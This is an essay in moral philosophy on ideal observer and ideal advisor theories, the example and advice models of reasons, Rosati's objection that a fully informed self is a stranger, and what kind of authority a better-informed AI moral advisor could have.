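# Example and advice models of idealized judges, and the authority of better-informed AI

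## Idealized judges and the kinds of authority they might have

In moral philosophy, an idealized judge is a real or imagined judge with more information, better reasoning or a fuller imagination than the person on whose behalf it judges. Many philosophers believe that what a person has reason to do, or what is good for her, depends on what such a judge would want or approve of. They disagree about what the judge must be like and why anyone should heed it. The idea is much older than computers, but it has recently come up in work on artificial intelligence, where researchers have proposed software to advise people on moral choices.

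An example from the English philosopher Bernard Williams shows why someone might appeal to a better-informed judge. In *Internal and external reasons* (Williams 1981), a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, when it actually holds petrol. Williams thought it far more natural to say that the man only thinks he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it than to say that he has one. If the man drinks, his desire and his false belief explain the act in the same way as they would if the belief were true, but Williams argued that claims about a person's reasons also concern what it is rational for him to do. He therefore held that a desire gives a person no reason to act if the desire itself depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to believe that the act would serve it. The first condition applies if the man wants to drink what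 is in this bottle, because that desire rests on his mistake. The second applies if he wants gin, since he is then mistaken only about how to satisfy his desire.

Ignorance can also hide a reason. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of someone who has no desire to taste pineapple now but would love it if he did. Eating some would still benefit him. In another example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. Part of what she lacks is a sense of what the life would be like. Williams thought imagination could supply such a sense. A person who pictures concretely what some development would involve may lose his desire for it or form a new desire.

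People's actual desires, then, are a poor guide to what is good for them, and the desires they would have if they knew more seem like a better one. Philosophers disagree about how much more they should know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) collects the main proposals. Michael Smith asks for full information, or at least no relevant false beliefs, and Stephen Darwall for a vivid awareness of everything relevant. Richard Brandt asks that the person go through what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, which means confronting her desires with the facts until they settle. Williams asks only for faultless deliberation from the motives she already has. The idealized judge may therefore know just one more fact than the actual person, as in the case of the drinker and the bottle, or may know everything.

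### Observers and advisors

The best-known example of an all-knowing judge is the ideal observer, which the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952. An ideal observer is informed, impartial and the same for everyone, and is not any particular person. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes Firth's definition, which holds that applying an ethical term such as "right" to something means saying that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Brandt took the reaction to be a feeling of approval.

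*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) lists the six traits Firth gave his observer. It is omniscient about non-ethical facts and "omnipercipient", meaning it can picture and use all those facts at the same time. It is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and, in every other respect, normal. Without the restriction to non-ethical facts, the definition would be circular, because the observer would already know which acts are right. Firth also could not limit the observer to the morally relevant facts, because choosing them would presuppose what he wanted to define.

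Firth admitted that any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God", and critics have asked what use it is to people who cannot take up its standpoint. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, sensibly replies that people need only predict the observer's reactions fairly reliably, much as one can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation. Firth also did not tell anyone to make decisions by imitating the observer. Ben-Moshe prefers to start from something closer to ordinary experience, the impartial spectator of the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith. People learn to see themselves through the eyes of others, discover that real onlookers are biased or ill informed, and come to imagine a fairer one.

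An ideal advisor, by contrast, is an improved version of one particular person. The clearest early statement comes from Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*. Take an actual person, A, and give him complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination, and no defect in reasoning about means to his ends. The result is A+. Then ask what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual situation. Railton's example is a traveler called Lonnie, who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make things worse, and that clear liquids would soon help, even though Lonnie would find them distasteful. So Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, and that is what is good for him. Railton asked what A+ wants for A, and not what A+ wants for himself, because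 the two can differ: A+ has no use for more information, while A may badly need some. (Michael Smith later built his contrast between copying one's better self and taking its advice on the same difference.)

Railton's theory is a full information account, the view that a person's good is fixed by what she would want, for herself or for her actual self, if she fully knew and imagined her options. Sobel traces such accounts back to John Stuart Mill. Jeremy Bentham had identified a person's good with pleasure. Mill replaced this with a test by competent judges, in which if someone fully acquainted with two things prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that one is better for her, regardless of its other features. Henry Sidgwick took up the idea in *The Methods of Ethics*, and Brandt, in 1979, and then Railton developed it into detailed theories. Michael Smith's 1994 book *The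 Moral Problem* belongs to the same line, although it concerns reasons for action rather than welfare. John Rawls, John Harsanyi and Richard Hare also endorsed or developed versions, so the view was for a time close to mainstream. It still has critics, and *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) is a recent criticism.

### Why the judge should resemble the person

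Nothing so far explains why Lonnie's judge should be a version of Lonnie, since a well-informed doctor could also have told him not to drink the milk. The case for making the judge a better version of him comes from two views about reasons and value that are easy to confuse.

Internalism about reasons is the view that a person's reasons must be linked to what could move her if she reasoned well. Williams gave the view its standard form. Each person has what he called a subjective motivational set, which includes her desires, loyalties, projects, habits of evaluation and patterns of emotional reaction, many of which will not be selfish. She has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her from that set to doing it. Williams understood deliberation broadly, to include finding means to ends, fitting several aims into one day, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters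 more, and working out what would make for an entertaining evening. He thought there was no sharp line between this kind of reasoning and inspiration or even conversion.

Williams's example of someone without a reason is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him there by reasoning. The family might still say that there is a reason for him to enlist. Williams thought that claims of this sort are false or confused. He argued that if something is a reason for a person to act, it must be possible for him to act for that reason, and the reason would then help to explain what he did. While Owen is indifferent to family honor, it doesn't explain anything he does. If he came to believe that it gives him a reason to enlist,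 he would have the motive. But he would have to arrive at that belief by deliberating correctly, and the example assumes that he has no motive to deliberate from. Moving speeches might change his mind, but not by correct deliberation.

Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, argues that this gives Williams much less than he wanted. Suppose it is enough that the person could come to act on the consideration somehow or other. Then radical brain surgery would do, and even someone with no interest in counting blades of grass could pass the test for having a reason to count them. Suppose instead that only sound deliberation from his present motives will do. Then the premise is simply internalism again. Sobel seems right about the argument, though internalism could be true on other grounds. (He thinks it is false.)

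Sobel also questions Williams's limits on how the improved deliberator may differ from the actual person. Williams allowed corrections of fact and reasoning but no added moral or prudential aims, because he thought every rational deliberator already has an interest in being correctly informed. Sobel replies that such an interest would at most give everyone a reason to become informed. Even if all rational people wanted to look at great works of art, it would not follow that sound deliberation is deliberation in front of a great painting.

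Subjectivism is the view that a person's own attitudes make things good for her or give her reasons. Internalists claim only that reasons and possible motives go together, which leaves open which explains the other. Some internalists think the reasons come first, and that a fully rational person is motivated by them because she is good at responding to reasons. Subjectivists think the attitudes come first. On their view, the fact that someone would want pineapple if he were informed makes it good for him, rather than just indicating that it has some further value for him. Subjectivists who appeal to improved attitudes instead of actual ones need to explain why, and David Enoch has argued that no such explanation is available.

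On both views, it matters whose attitudes the judge has. *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert 2016) gives the example of Jane, who enjoys Russian novels and so may have a reason to read *War and Peace* over the summer, and Mike, who enjoys no novels and may have none. An advisor who shared Jane's tastes and ignored Mike's would be no help to Mike, however much it knew about Tolstoy. On an internalist view, it might recommend something that Mike could not reach by sound reasoning. The problem is deeper on a subjectivist view, because Mike's attitudes are the source of his good and the advisor would be consulting someone else's. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by Connie Rosati, reports her version of the requirement, that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Critics describe a judge's failure to meet this requirement as alienation, because the verdict has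 no authority for a person who has no reason to care what that judge wants.

One way to escape the requirement is to accept convergence, the claim that all fully rational agents would end up with the same desires about what is to be done, whatever desires they started from. Michael Smith is optimistic that convergence is true, though nobody has tested it and it is hard to see how anyone could. If it is true, it hardly matters whose better self gives the advice, and the ideal advisor looks much like an ideal observer. Richard Joyce accepts most of Smith's account of reasons but rejects convergence, because he thinks that where people end up depends on where they began.

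### Three kinds of authority

Resemblance is one question about a judge. Another is what its verdict does, and here everyday judges are a better guide than imaginary ones.

A football referee has *constitutive authority* over the score, because a goal counts when and because she awards it. If a photograph later shows that the ball never crossed the line, she was wrong about the ball, but the result stands. In ethics, a judge has constitutive authority when its verdict makes something right or good. Kawall says explicitly that ideal observer theorists claim this authority for their observer, whose approval makes acts right rather than detecting a rightness they already have. Sobel describes full information accounts similarly.

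A doctor has *evidential authority*. Her diagnosis of pneumonia is evidence that the patient has it, but he would have it even if she had missed it. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliable she is, and a scan or a second doctor can outweigh it. Similarly, a moral judge has evidential authority when its verdict is evidence of what is right or good independently of that verdict. Someone could accept every item in Firth's description of the observer and still think it has only evidential authority. Ben-Moshe favors the constitutive reading but does not claim to have ruled out the evidential one.

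Railton's view is harder to classify than one would expect. He writes that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances, rather than the wants Lonnie-Plus would have, make it true that clear liquids are good for Lonnie. Lonnie-Plus's wants reflect those facts, so to that extent he resembles the doctor more than the referee, even though many of the facts are about what Lonnie is disposed to like.

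An officer has *practical authority*, as does a judge whose directive is itself a reason to comply. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, start from the idea that this is authority over action, not belief. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made the stronger claim, quoted by Himma in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, that people under an authority ought to do as he says "because he says so". On Raz's view, the order also replaces some of their other reasons rather than simply being weighed alongside them. Suppose a lieutenant orders her platoon to move at five in the morning. Her sergeant may know the ground better and may even be right that six would be wiser, but his view is only an opinion, and the soldiers have an order to move at five. Himma's title makes the converse point that being smarter than someone does not by itself give you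 a right to direct them.

These kinds of authority are easy to confuse, partly because the same words can express all of them. A doctor's "Take these twice a day" has the grammar of an order, but a patient who doesn't take the pills is probably making a mistake about his health, not disobeying anyone. More knowledge tends to improve a judge's evidential authority, but it takes further argument to show that it brings either of the other kinds.

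### The question about AI

Jonathan Harrison, an early critic of Firth, thought it quite certain that no ideal observer exists. Giubilini and Savulescu grant that no human could be one, and propose software that would come closer. Their artificial moral advisor would gather the facts, apply moral principles that the user supplies, and report which option fits them best, even for small choices such as which bin to put an empty cup in. Its advice would therefore be conditional on the user's principles ("if these are your principles, then you ought to do this"), unlike the judgments of Firth's observer. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a version made from several language models and traces the idea back to Firth through this proposal. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports the hope that such systems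 would be more consistent and impartial than human advisors, and the reply that they should help people reflect rather than act as arbiters.

Suppose an AI system knows more than any person and imagines more fully what each of a person's options would be like. It is a better-informed judge than she is, but it is not an idealized version of her or of anyone else. What authority could it have over her moral decisions, whether constitutive, evidential or practical?

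## The better self as an example and as an advisor

A person can treat her better self as an example and do what it would do, or treat it as an advisor and do what it would want her to do. Both approaches often lead to the same action. Anyone who knew that Williams's bottle held petrol would refuse to drink from it, and would want the man in his example to refuse too. The approaches differ when the right thing for a person to do depends on her shortcomings, because her better self does not share them.

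Smith (1995), in *Internal Reasons*, called these the example model and the advice model and treated them as two readings of internalism. He agreed with Williams that a person's reasons depend on what she would want if she were fully rational. But that leaves open whether the desire is about what her fully rational self does or what her actual self does. Let A be the actual person, A+ her fully rational self, C A's circumstances, and φ any act.

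- *Example model*: A has a reason to φ in C if and only if A+, in A's place, would want to φ.
- *Advice model*: A has a reason to φ in C if and only if A+ would want A to φ in C.

As García Duque (2019) explains in *The concept of 'rationality' in the practical sphere*, Smith pictured the two models using two possible worlds, one containing A and the other containing A's better self, A+. On the advice model, A+ forms a desire about what A should do in A's world. On the example model, her desire is about what she does in her own world, and A has to copy her.

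### The squash player

Smith's argument for the advice model relies on a case he adapted from a 1975 paper by Gary Watson. A has just lost a game of squash so badly that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racket. The desire comes entirely from anger and frustration, so A+, who is calm, does not have it. A+ would walk over and shake the opponent's hand, because that would be good sportsmanship, but if A walked over, she would hit him.

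On the example model, A has a reason to go up to the winner anyway, because A+ would want to. On the advice model, A+ allows for A's temper and wants her to keep away. Smith recommends that the loser smile politely and leave as soon as possible. Overton (1996), reviewing the paper, describes this as asking the better self what to do "given my hang-ups".

A defender of the example model might object that A+ was never in A's place, because A's place includes being furious. In the introduction to the later collection *Ethics and the A Priori*, Smith (2004) does describe the model as one on which A+ wants something for herself in her own ideal circumstances, which are not A's. But it is hard to see how A+ could be put in A's place. If she becomes as angry as A and as likely to lose control, she is no longer fully rational and A has nothing to gain by copying her, but if she stays calm, she is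 not in C.

Williams saw this difficulty too, in a reply to John McDowell that Tubert quotes. He wrote that if the circumstances include the agent's own ethical imperfection, then the *phronimos*, Aristotle's person of practical wisdom, cannot be in them. He added that a man who knows his self-control is unreliable has good reason to avoid some things that a temperate man could do safely. The advice model avoids this problem because A+ only has to know about C, not be in it. This is probably the best argument for the model, since it doesn't depend on intuitions about the squash example.

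### Reasons that come from falling short

The mistake in the example model is called the conditional fallacy, a name from a 1978 paper by Robert Shope. Roughly, people commit it when they explain how something is by how it would be under a certain condition, and overlook that the condition would change the thing itself. For example, asking someone whether she is asleep is a bad way to find out, because the question may wake her. Similarly, making a person fully rational may remove the reasons we wanted to know about.

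Reasons to seek information are the clearest case. Someone about to have an operation has a reason to find out about the risks. Her fully informed self already knows them and so has no reason to find out. If A's reasons had to match those of A+, nobody would have a reason to learn a fact that bears on her choice, which would be an odd result for a theory that gives information such an important role.

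The same applies to reasoning ability. Sušnik (2017), in *Ideal Self In Non-Ideal Circumstances*, discusses a man who constantly makes logical mistakes and has the chance to take a logic course. His fully rational self makes no mistakes, so he would have no interest in taking the course. But the man surely has a reason to take it, and his fully rational self would want him to.

Railton had allowed for this nine years before Smith's paper, because his test of a person's good concerns what A+ wants for A. He summed up a person's non-moral good as "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

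The case of Lonnie, the dehydrated traveler who craves milk, fits both models as far as the drink is concerned. If Lonnie-Plus had the same upset stomach, he would choose clear liquids for himself, and Lonnie could safely copy him. But Railton also points out that people often cannot detect dehydration by introspection, so Lonnie may need to ask a pharmacist what is wrong with him. Lonnie-Plus already knows and would not ask, so Lonnie would do better to follow what Lonnie-Plus wants him to do than to copy him.

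Railton thought that idealization could still cause problems. Giving someone complete information may change the psychology we are trying to learn about, and A+ may be unable to set aside entirely what he wants in his own condition when he considers A's. Railton called this a measurement problem and compared it to the way asking people about their preferences tends to change those preferences. He saw it as grounds for caution rather than skepticism. Still, the advice model does not remove every effect of idealization, because all that information has changed A+, even though his wishes are now about the right person.

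### Doubts about the squash case

García Duque thinks the distinction between the models is artificial. He asks what stops A+ from advising A to shake hands. Good sportsmen do so all the time, and people who teach games insist on self-control. If A can deliberate, she could follow the best possible advice instead of a compromise. But this changes the example, because Smith's player would go over and hit the opponent. If A can and will master her temper, A+ will want her to shake hands, and the models agree.

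García Duque makes a better point about why A+ might tell A to leave. A+ might think that A cannot control herself, that she could but won't, or only that she is more likely to accept easier advice. Smith's case works on either of the first two assumptions, because it requires that A would hit her opponent if she went near him, but not that she is unable to do anything else.

A reviewer of *Ethics and the A Priori* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* thinks Smith is unfair to the example model. A+ is supposed to be recognizably A, so she could surely set an example that suits A's present state, such as leaving the court quietly and with dignity. Some people who are furious at losing would find advice patronizing and respond much better to an example.

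That may be true of some people, but it is hard to see why this A+ leaves the court, since she is in no danger of hitting anyone. If she leaves because A needs to leave, her action expresses a wish about what A should do, and the example model has become the advice model. The reviewer holds that the debate collapses if advisors may also adapt what they say to whatever would appeal to A. But Smith asked what gives A a reason to leave, not how best to get her to leave.

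A more serious worry concerns Smith and Philip Pettit's later claim, in *External reasons* (2006, quoted by Tubert), that on the advice model A has "no reason at all" to walk over and shake hands. Sušnik replies that A's anger prevents her from acting on the reason but does not take it away. A is able to deliberate but is failing to do so, so the obstacle has to be removed.

It seems more natural to say that the player has some reason to shake hands and more reason to leave. The advice model can accommodate this if A+ has several desires for A, some stronger than others. Sušnik notes that Smith drew such a distinction elsewhere. On that version, A+'s desires for A give A reasons that may be outweighed, while the advice A+ would give determines what A has most reason to do.

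### Whether the advice model is still internalist

Internalism links a person's reasons with her motives. Robert Johnson objected in 1997 that the advice model breaks this link, because "it connects reasons to advice" instead. A+ wants A to leave the court, but A+ does not want to leave it herself, because she has no need to. A may not want to leave either. On the advice model, then, A can have a reason to do something that neither A nor A+ wants to do. Smith could repair the model by requiring that a reason be one that would move A to act if she were rational. But A's reasons would then depend on what A+ would want to do, which would turn the advice model back into the example model. Johnson therefore preferred to keep the example model.

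Sušnik describes a more extreme case that Johnson added in 1999. A man wakes up believing he is James Bond. His better self would advise him to seek medical help. The man cannot act on that advice, because he does not think anything is wrong with him. His better self cannot act on it either, because the better self has no delusion to treat. The man might still go to a hospital, but for some other reason.

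Sobel made a similar argument in 2001 but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought the advice model better than the example model, so he gave up the requirement that a reason be able to explain an action. He called a reason *fragile* if A has it and A+ lacks it, as with a reason to seek information. Some reasons are even *superfragile*. For example, there might be a distinctive taste that people are glad to have tried once but have no desire to try again. The taste itself could not move someone who has never had it, because they don't know what it is like, or someone who has had it, because they no longer want it. Yet the experienced person would recommend it to the other.

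Sobel's position shows that a subjectivist can reject internalism. He still believes that the person's own attitudes give her a reason to try the taste, and denies only that the reason must be able to motivate her. Robertson (2003) replied in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* that neither kind of reason threatens internalism.

Smith has his own account of how advice can move someone, which goes through her beliefs. Suppose A believes that she would want herself to leave the court if her desires were fully coherent. If she has no desire to leave, her mind is less coherent than it would be if she had one. Rational people have a capacity to correct such mismatches, so the belief can produce the desire. (He admits that the explanation he gave in 1995 was wrong and that he settled on this one later.)

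This is a fair reply to Johnson's general complaint. The squash player can realize that she is about to lose control and walk off for that reason, even though her calm self never could. But the reply doesn't work for the man who thinks he is James Bond, because he cannot form the corresponding belief about himself.

Railton's position is easier to defend, since his theory is about a person's good and not directly about her reasons. He wanted facts about her good to help explain how satisfactory she finds her life. He imagines another dehydrated traveler, Tad, who wants clear liquids, drinks them and perks up while Lonnie remains listless. Whether Tad knows the standard treatment or is just lucky, the match between his wants and his interests partly explains his recovery. Railton did want a person's good to have some connection with her motivation, but a looser one. People who become vividly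 convinced that they would not want themselves to want something, if they knew more, usually feel that this counts against pursuing it. He was content for this to be a fact about human psychology rather than a requirement of reason.

### Tubert's repair

Tubert tries to keep both the advice model and the link with motives by specifying more exactly what C includes. Smith had accepted that C includes some of a person's preferences. If one colleague prefers wine and another beer, the good wine at a nearby bar may give only the first a reason to go there. But some desires, such as the desire to drink what is in the petrol bottle, clearly should not count, and Smith gave no rule for deciding which do.

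Tubert's rule uses a distinction, which Thomas Nagel also drew, between motivated and unmotivated desires. A motivated desire depends on another desire through reasoning. For example, someone may want to take the number 5 bus because she wants to go to the beach and believes the bus goes there. If the bus goes somewhere else, or if she no longer cares about the beach, she should lose the desire to take it. Her desire to be at the beach, however, may simply be one she woke up with. In that case it is unmotivated, and nobody can criticize it as a mistake about how to get something else. An advisor may therefore correct A's motivated desires but must take her unmotivated ones as given.

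In Tubert's formula, A has a reason to φ in circumstances C if and only if a version of A who deliberates soundly would advise A to φ in C, where C includes A's capacities and unmotivated desires. Tubert also adds a condition about explanation, that a consideration gives A a reason to φ only if there is a possible world in which A φs in C because that consideration motivates her. This excludes the radical brain surgery that worried Sobel, because surgery would change A's capacities, which are part of C.

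Tubert argues that the person who judges must be separate from the person who acts, even if A's limits are already part of C. In some cases, those limits are what prevent A from deliberating soundly. It then makes no sense to ask what A would do in C if she deliberated soundly, because she would have to deliberate soundly and not deliberate soundly at the same time.

Taking A's desires as given is not enough to answer Johnson. An advisor can pay close attention to everything A cares about and still want her to do something that nobody would be moved to do. Tubert's condition about explanation supplies the missing connection to motivation. It also avoids Johnson's dilemma, because it requires A, with her temper and limited self-control, to be able to act on the reason, and not A+.

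Tubert responds to Sobel's example of the taste by pointing out that a trusted friend could convince someone that it is worth trying. Sobel could object that the friend's recommendation then moves her, rather than the taste. But if she tries it because it is extraordinary, she is still acting on that fact, even though she knows it only from her friend. People often act on facts they have learned from others, so Tubert's argument seems stronger.

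The repair handles other cases less well. The squash player's desire to hit her opponent comes from anger rather than from reasoning about some further aim, so it looks unmotivated, and A+ has to take it as given. Smith's example depends on this, but it leaves unclear whether the desire gives the player at least a weak reason to hit him. Presumably A+ would advise against hitting him because of other things the player cares about, and a player who cared about little else might get different advice.

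The delusion is harder still. Tubert accepts that a consideration gives A no reason if A could not recognize and respond to it in her circumstances. So if the man cannot come to doubt that he is James Bond, he has no reason to see a doctor. Sušnik, who defends Williams without using the advice model, accepts the same result. He adds that the man may still have true beliefs about his past that conflict with being Bond, in which case he might reason his way to the truth and so would have a reason after all. This softens the result, but the man still has less reason to get help the more complete his delusion is, which is the result's strangest feature.

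Sušnik also asks why the advisor should be A's own better self. Anybody who knew the facts and reasoned well could advise A, and reasons that come from an outsider hardly seem internal. On Tubert's version, any competent advisor would have to work from A's basic desires, because those desires are part of C. A's reasons then remain tied to A, but it matters much less who gives the advice. Convergence would make Sušnik's question moot. But in *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) considers his old argument for convergence a failure, though he still describes the better self as an advisor.

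### Whether all advised reasons are internal

Smith and Pettit had used the advice model for a different purpose, which was to make room for the external reasons that Williams had rejected. As Tubert sets out their view, they found three independent conditions in Williams's account. One concerns the rational capacities that A+ has, and the dispute turns on the other two:

- (a) A+ wants A to φ in C.
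- (b) A has the capacity to recognize and respond to the fact stated in (a).

They proposed that every reason satisfies (a). Internal reasons satisfy (b) as well, and external reasons do not.

Tubert argues that nothing could satisfy (a) without satisfying (b). In the squash case, A+ has to take A's psychological limits into account, or she would want A to shake hands. Suppose A+ is inclined to advise A to φ, but then notices that A could not recognize or respond to the considerations in favor of φ-ing. Tubert counts this inability as another limit that A+ must take into account, so A+ will no longer want A to φ. If Tubert is right, the advice model yields only internal reasons, and the cases that led Smith to adopt it become evidence against external reasons.

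The two limits are different. A+ wants the squash player to keep away from her opponent because of what would happen if she went near him. But someone's inability to see why she should do something doesn't by itself make doing it harmful. The man who thinks he is James Bond cannot go to the hospital for the reason that he is ill, but he could go because he expects to meet a contact there, and A+ may well want him to go. If so, (a) is true and (b) is false, which is what Smith and Pettit need.

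Tubert's answer depends on what counts as advice. On her view, the only desires of A+ that matter are those A+ would express in sincere advice, addressed to the part of A that can reason. Nobody would advise a friend to spread her wings and fly to work, and Tubert thinks nobody would advise her to act on considerations she could not respond to. Williams likewise held that "I cannot" puts a stop to advice. In an example from Eric Wiland, a therapist tells a couple to abstain from sex so that they will have more of it. Tubert regards this as treatment and not advice, because the therapist is managing the couple's behavior instead of addressing their reason. She could say the same of sending the deluded man to meet an imaginary contact.

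Tubert's conclusion follows if A+ may want A to do only what A+ could sincerely recommend to her. But Smith and Pettit's condition (a) is about what A+ wants A to do, and A+ can want A to do something without being able to convince her of the reasons for it. Smith and Pettit could accept Tubert's use of the word "advice" and still keep their external reasons. Her argument works against a theory on which reasons are advice that the person could take, but not against one on which they depend on what the person's better self wants her to do.

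### What the advice model was meant to answer

Smith aimed his 1995 argument at people who read internalism as treating the better self as an example to copy, not at the critics of ideal advisors. Railton's theory had used an advisor since 1986, and Connie Rosati's targets included such theories when she objected in 1995 that a fully informed self would be a stranger. Sobel's doubts about whether one mind could judge every possible life also apply to a better self who judges on someone else's behalf.

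The advice model therefore doesn't answer either of them. A+ can know all about A's temper and still be too unlike A for her wishes to matter to A, or still be unable to compare all the lives A might lead. Tubert replies to Rosati that the advisor need not be fully rational and only has to deliberate soundly about the matter at hand, which makes her more like a wiser version of A than a different person. But if that reply works, it does so by improving A less, and someone who prefers the example model could make the same change.

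## Rosati's objection that the fully informed self is a stranger

Someone who came to know everything about the lives open to her would probably change in other ways too. Connie Rosati thought this undermined full information accounts of a person's good, and she attacked them at length in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, published in the journal *Ethics* in January 1995. In the first half of the paper, she assumed that a fully informed advisor could exist and asked why its wishes should matter to the actual person. In the second half, she argued that no advisor could fully appreciate very different lives and still have a point of view from which to compare them.

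The argument of the first half goes roughly like this:

1. Something can be good for a person only if it connects with what she cares about, or could care about in ordinary good conditions.
2. If her good is whatever her ideal advisor would want for her, then learning that the advisor wants something for her must have some pull on her.
3. Becoming fully informed takes capacities and sensibilities that she may lack.
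4. Acquiring them can change her character, including in ways that she rejects.
5. She may therefore have no cause to care what the advisor wants for her.
6. If so, the advisor's wishes do not determine what is good for her.

Premise 2 is less demanding than it may look. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, quotes Rosati as saying that the information about what you would want "will have pull for you, even if X itself still fails to move you". Lonnie, Railton's dehydrated traveler, finds clear liquids distasteful. But he would probably reach for a glass if someone convinced him that he would want himself to drink them if he knew what was wrong with him, and Rosati requires no more pull than that. She also requires it only under "ordinary optimal conditions". According to Norlin, who reviewed the paper in the year it appeared, these are conditions in which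 a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information, so someone too depressed to care about anything is not a counterexample.

Railton accepted something close to premise 1. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, quotes Railton's complaint that a theory has "an intolerably alienated conception" of a person's good if that good could fail to engage him at all. But Railton required only that a person's good engage him "at least if he were rational or aware", so perhaps only the improved person would feel the attraction. Rosati wanted the actual person to care as well, at least about what the improved one wants. Most of their disagreement is about premise 2.

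### Why the information changes the advisor

Shemmer explains how full information accounts came to need such an unusual advisor. The first step is to ask what a person would want if she knew all about the thing she desires. Many philosophers think she must also know about the alternatives, though Shemmer is not sure they are right. She may be unable to understand all this information, so we have to suppose she has a better mind. And even a clever person who has all the facts about two films doesn't know how each would affect her unless she has seen them.

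If the choice is between whole lives rather than films, A+ must have experienced every life that A could lead. Each addition is a sensible response to a problem with the previous version, but the final A+ has a mind and a past that A lacks. Shemmer's example is an uneducated laborer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving complicated theorems. That self would love to work on a hard mathematical question, but it is difficult to see what this has to do with a good life for the laborer.

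Norlin thinks that how much a person knows is a separate question from whether their viewpoint is personal. People tend to associate limited information with a personal viewpoint and full information with one from which things look the same to everyone, so they might suspect that all fully informed people would be alike and that nothing of A would remain in A+. But a philosopher can hold that two people who knew everything would still want different things. If so, A+ may keep many of A's basic tastes, and Rosati cannot assume that information replaces A's whole personality. She can still argue that it changes the parts that matter to a particular choice.

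### The tactless friend

In Rosati's example, as Norlin describes it, a person, A, freely points out her friends' faults and failures. A's fully informed self, A+, has to understand all of A's options, including what it is like for the friends to hear these remarks, and she must empathize with them to grasp their discomfort. A may lack this capacity for empathy. Once A+ has it, she may want A to keep her criticisms to herself, and A may not care at all that A+ wants this. Norlin compares A to someone who hates chocolate and doesn't have to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her would like her to.

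The comparison is a little unfair to the advisor, because the chocolate lover is merely different from the chocolate hater, whereas A+ acquired empathy to find something out. Sobel describes a man who has never tasted pineapple and whose better-informed self loves it. That is a good sign that the man would enjoy pineapple too, but the chocolate lover's enthusiasm is no sign that the chocolate hater would enjoy the pie.

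The tactless friend could resemble either of these two, depending on what else she wants. She may like having friends and not have noticed that they are starting to avoid her. Then A+ knows something that matters to A given what she already wants, and the advice will motivate her to some degree once she hears the reason for it. Rosati's objection requires an A who would be unmoved even then, because she doesn't care about her friends' discomfort and would not miss them if they left. Such people are presumably less common than tactless ones, but a theory of what is good for people has to cover them too.

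Understanding how others feel is also different from caring about it. A good swindler can tell what his victims are feeling and has no wish to spare them. If A+ could know how the friends feel and remain as blunt as A, the example would not support premise 4. Rosati can reply that she claims only that information *can* change someone's character. A full information account also requires A+ to imagine the hurt vividly, as the friends experience it, and few people could do that repeatedly without it changing how they wanted to treat their friends. That seems right, but it makes the change a likely effect of becoming informed rather than part of being informed.

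Norlin replies that whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted for them is an empirical question, which he leaves open. Railton had already claimed that people who become convinced they would not want themselves to want something usually feel that this counts against pursuing it. If Railton is right, most people respond to their better selves in the way premise 2 requires.

But "usually" allows for exceptions, and premise 2 applies to each person's good separately. If even one person were calm, had all the available information and still didn't care what A+ wanted for her, then on Rosati's view the account would be wrong about her. Finding that everyone does care wouldn't be enough either, because we could still ask whether they have any reason to, as we can with people who care about their horoscopes.

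The objection applies to an advisor with constitutive authority but would have little force against one with merely evidential authority. Doctors are strangers to most of their patients, and their diagnoses are no less useful. Railton could use some of this in his defense, since he traced what is good for Lonnie to facts about Lonnie. But in the case of the tactless friend, it is hard to say which facts about her would make tact good for her. If she would never miss her friends and gets nothing else out of being kind to them, the only thing left that could make tact good for her is that A+ wants it for her.

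### What would make the advisor's wishes count

A person who hears what A+ wants for her may object that the fully informed person is "not really her", a phrase Shemmer quotes from Rosati. Rosati was not sure how much this proved. She did not think A+ had to be the same person as A in the ordinary sense. She wrote that A+'s standpoint need only address the concerns that had made people look for a "bird's-eye point of view". If it did, they could accept the authority of whoever occupied it. Shemmer adds that this may be all the authority an internalist needs.

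This is a large concession, because it means that A+ can be very unlike A and still have authority over her. That authority depends on why A wanted a better-informed opinion. Lonnie wanted to stop feeling miserable, and Lonnie-Plus can help him with that however strange his mind has become. If the tactless friend wants to know why people leave her parties early, A+ can tell her. But if she wants to know whether to change jobs, and A+ mainly wants her to be gentler with her colleagues, she could fairly object that A+ hasn't answered her question. By Rosati's test, then, A+ may have authority on some matters and none on others. This is awkward for a full information account, on which A+ determines everything that is good for A.

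Sometimes people want a better standpoint because they are dissatisfied with who they are. Rosati thought that full information accounts deal badly with such cases. According to Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati's reason is that these accounts identify a person with her current system of motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Someone with a quick temper may admire patient people and want to become one. If A+ just has her present motives and a great deal more information, A+ may be just as irritable and see nothing wrong with it.

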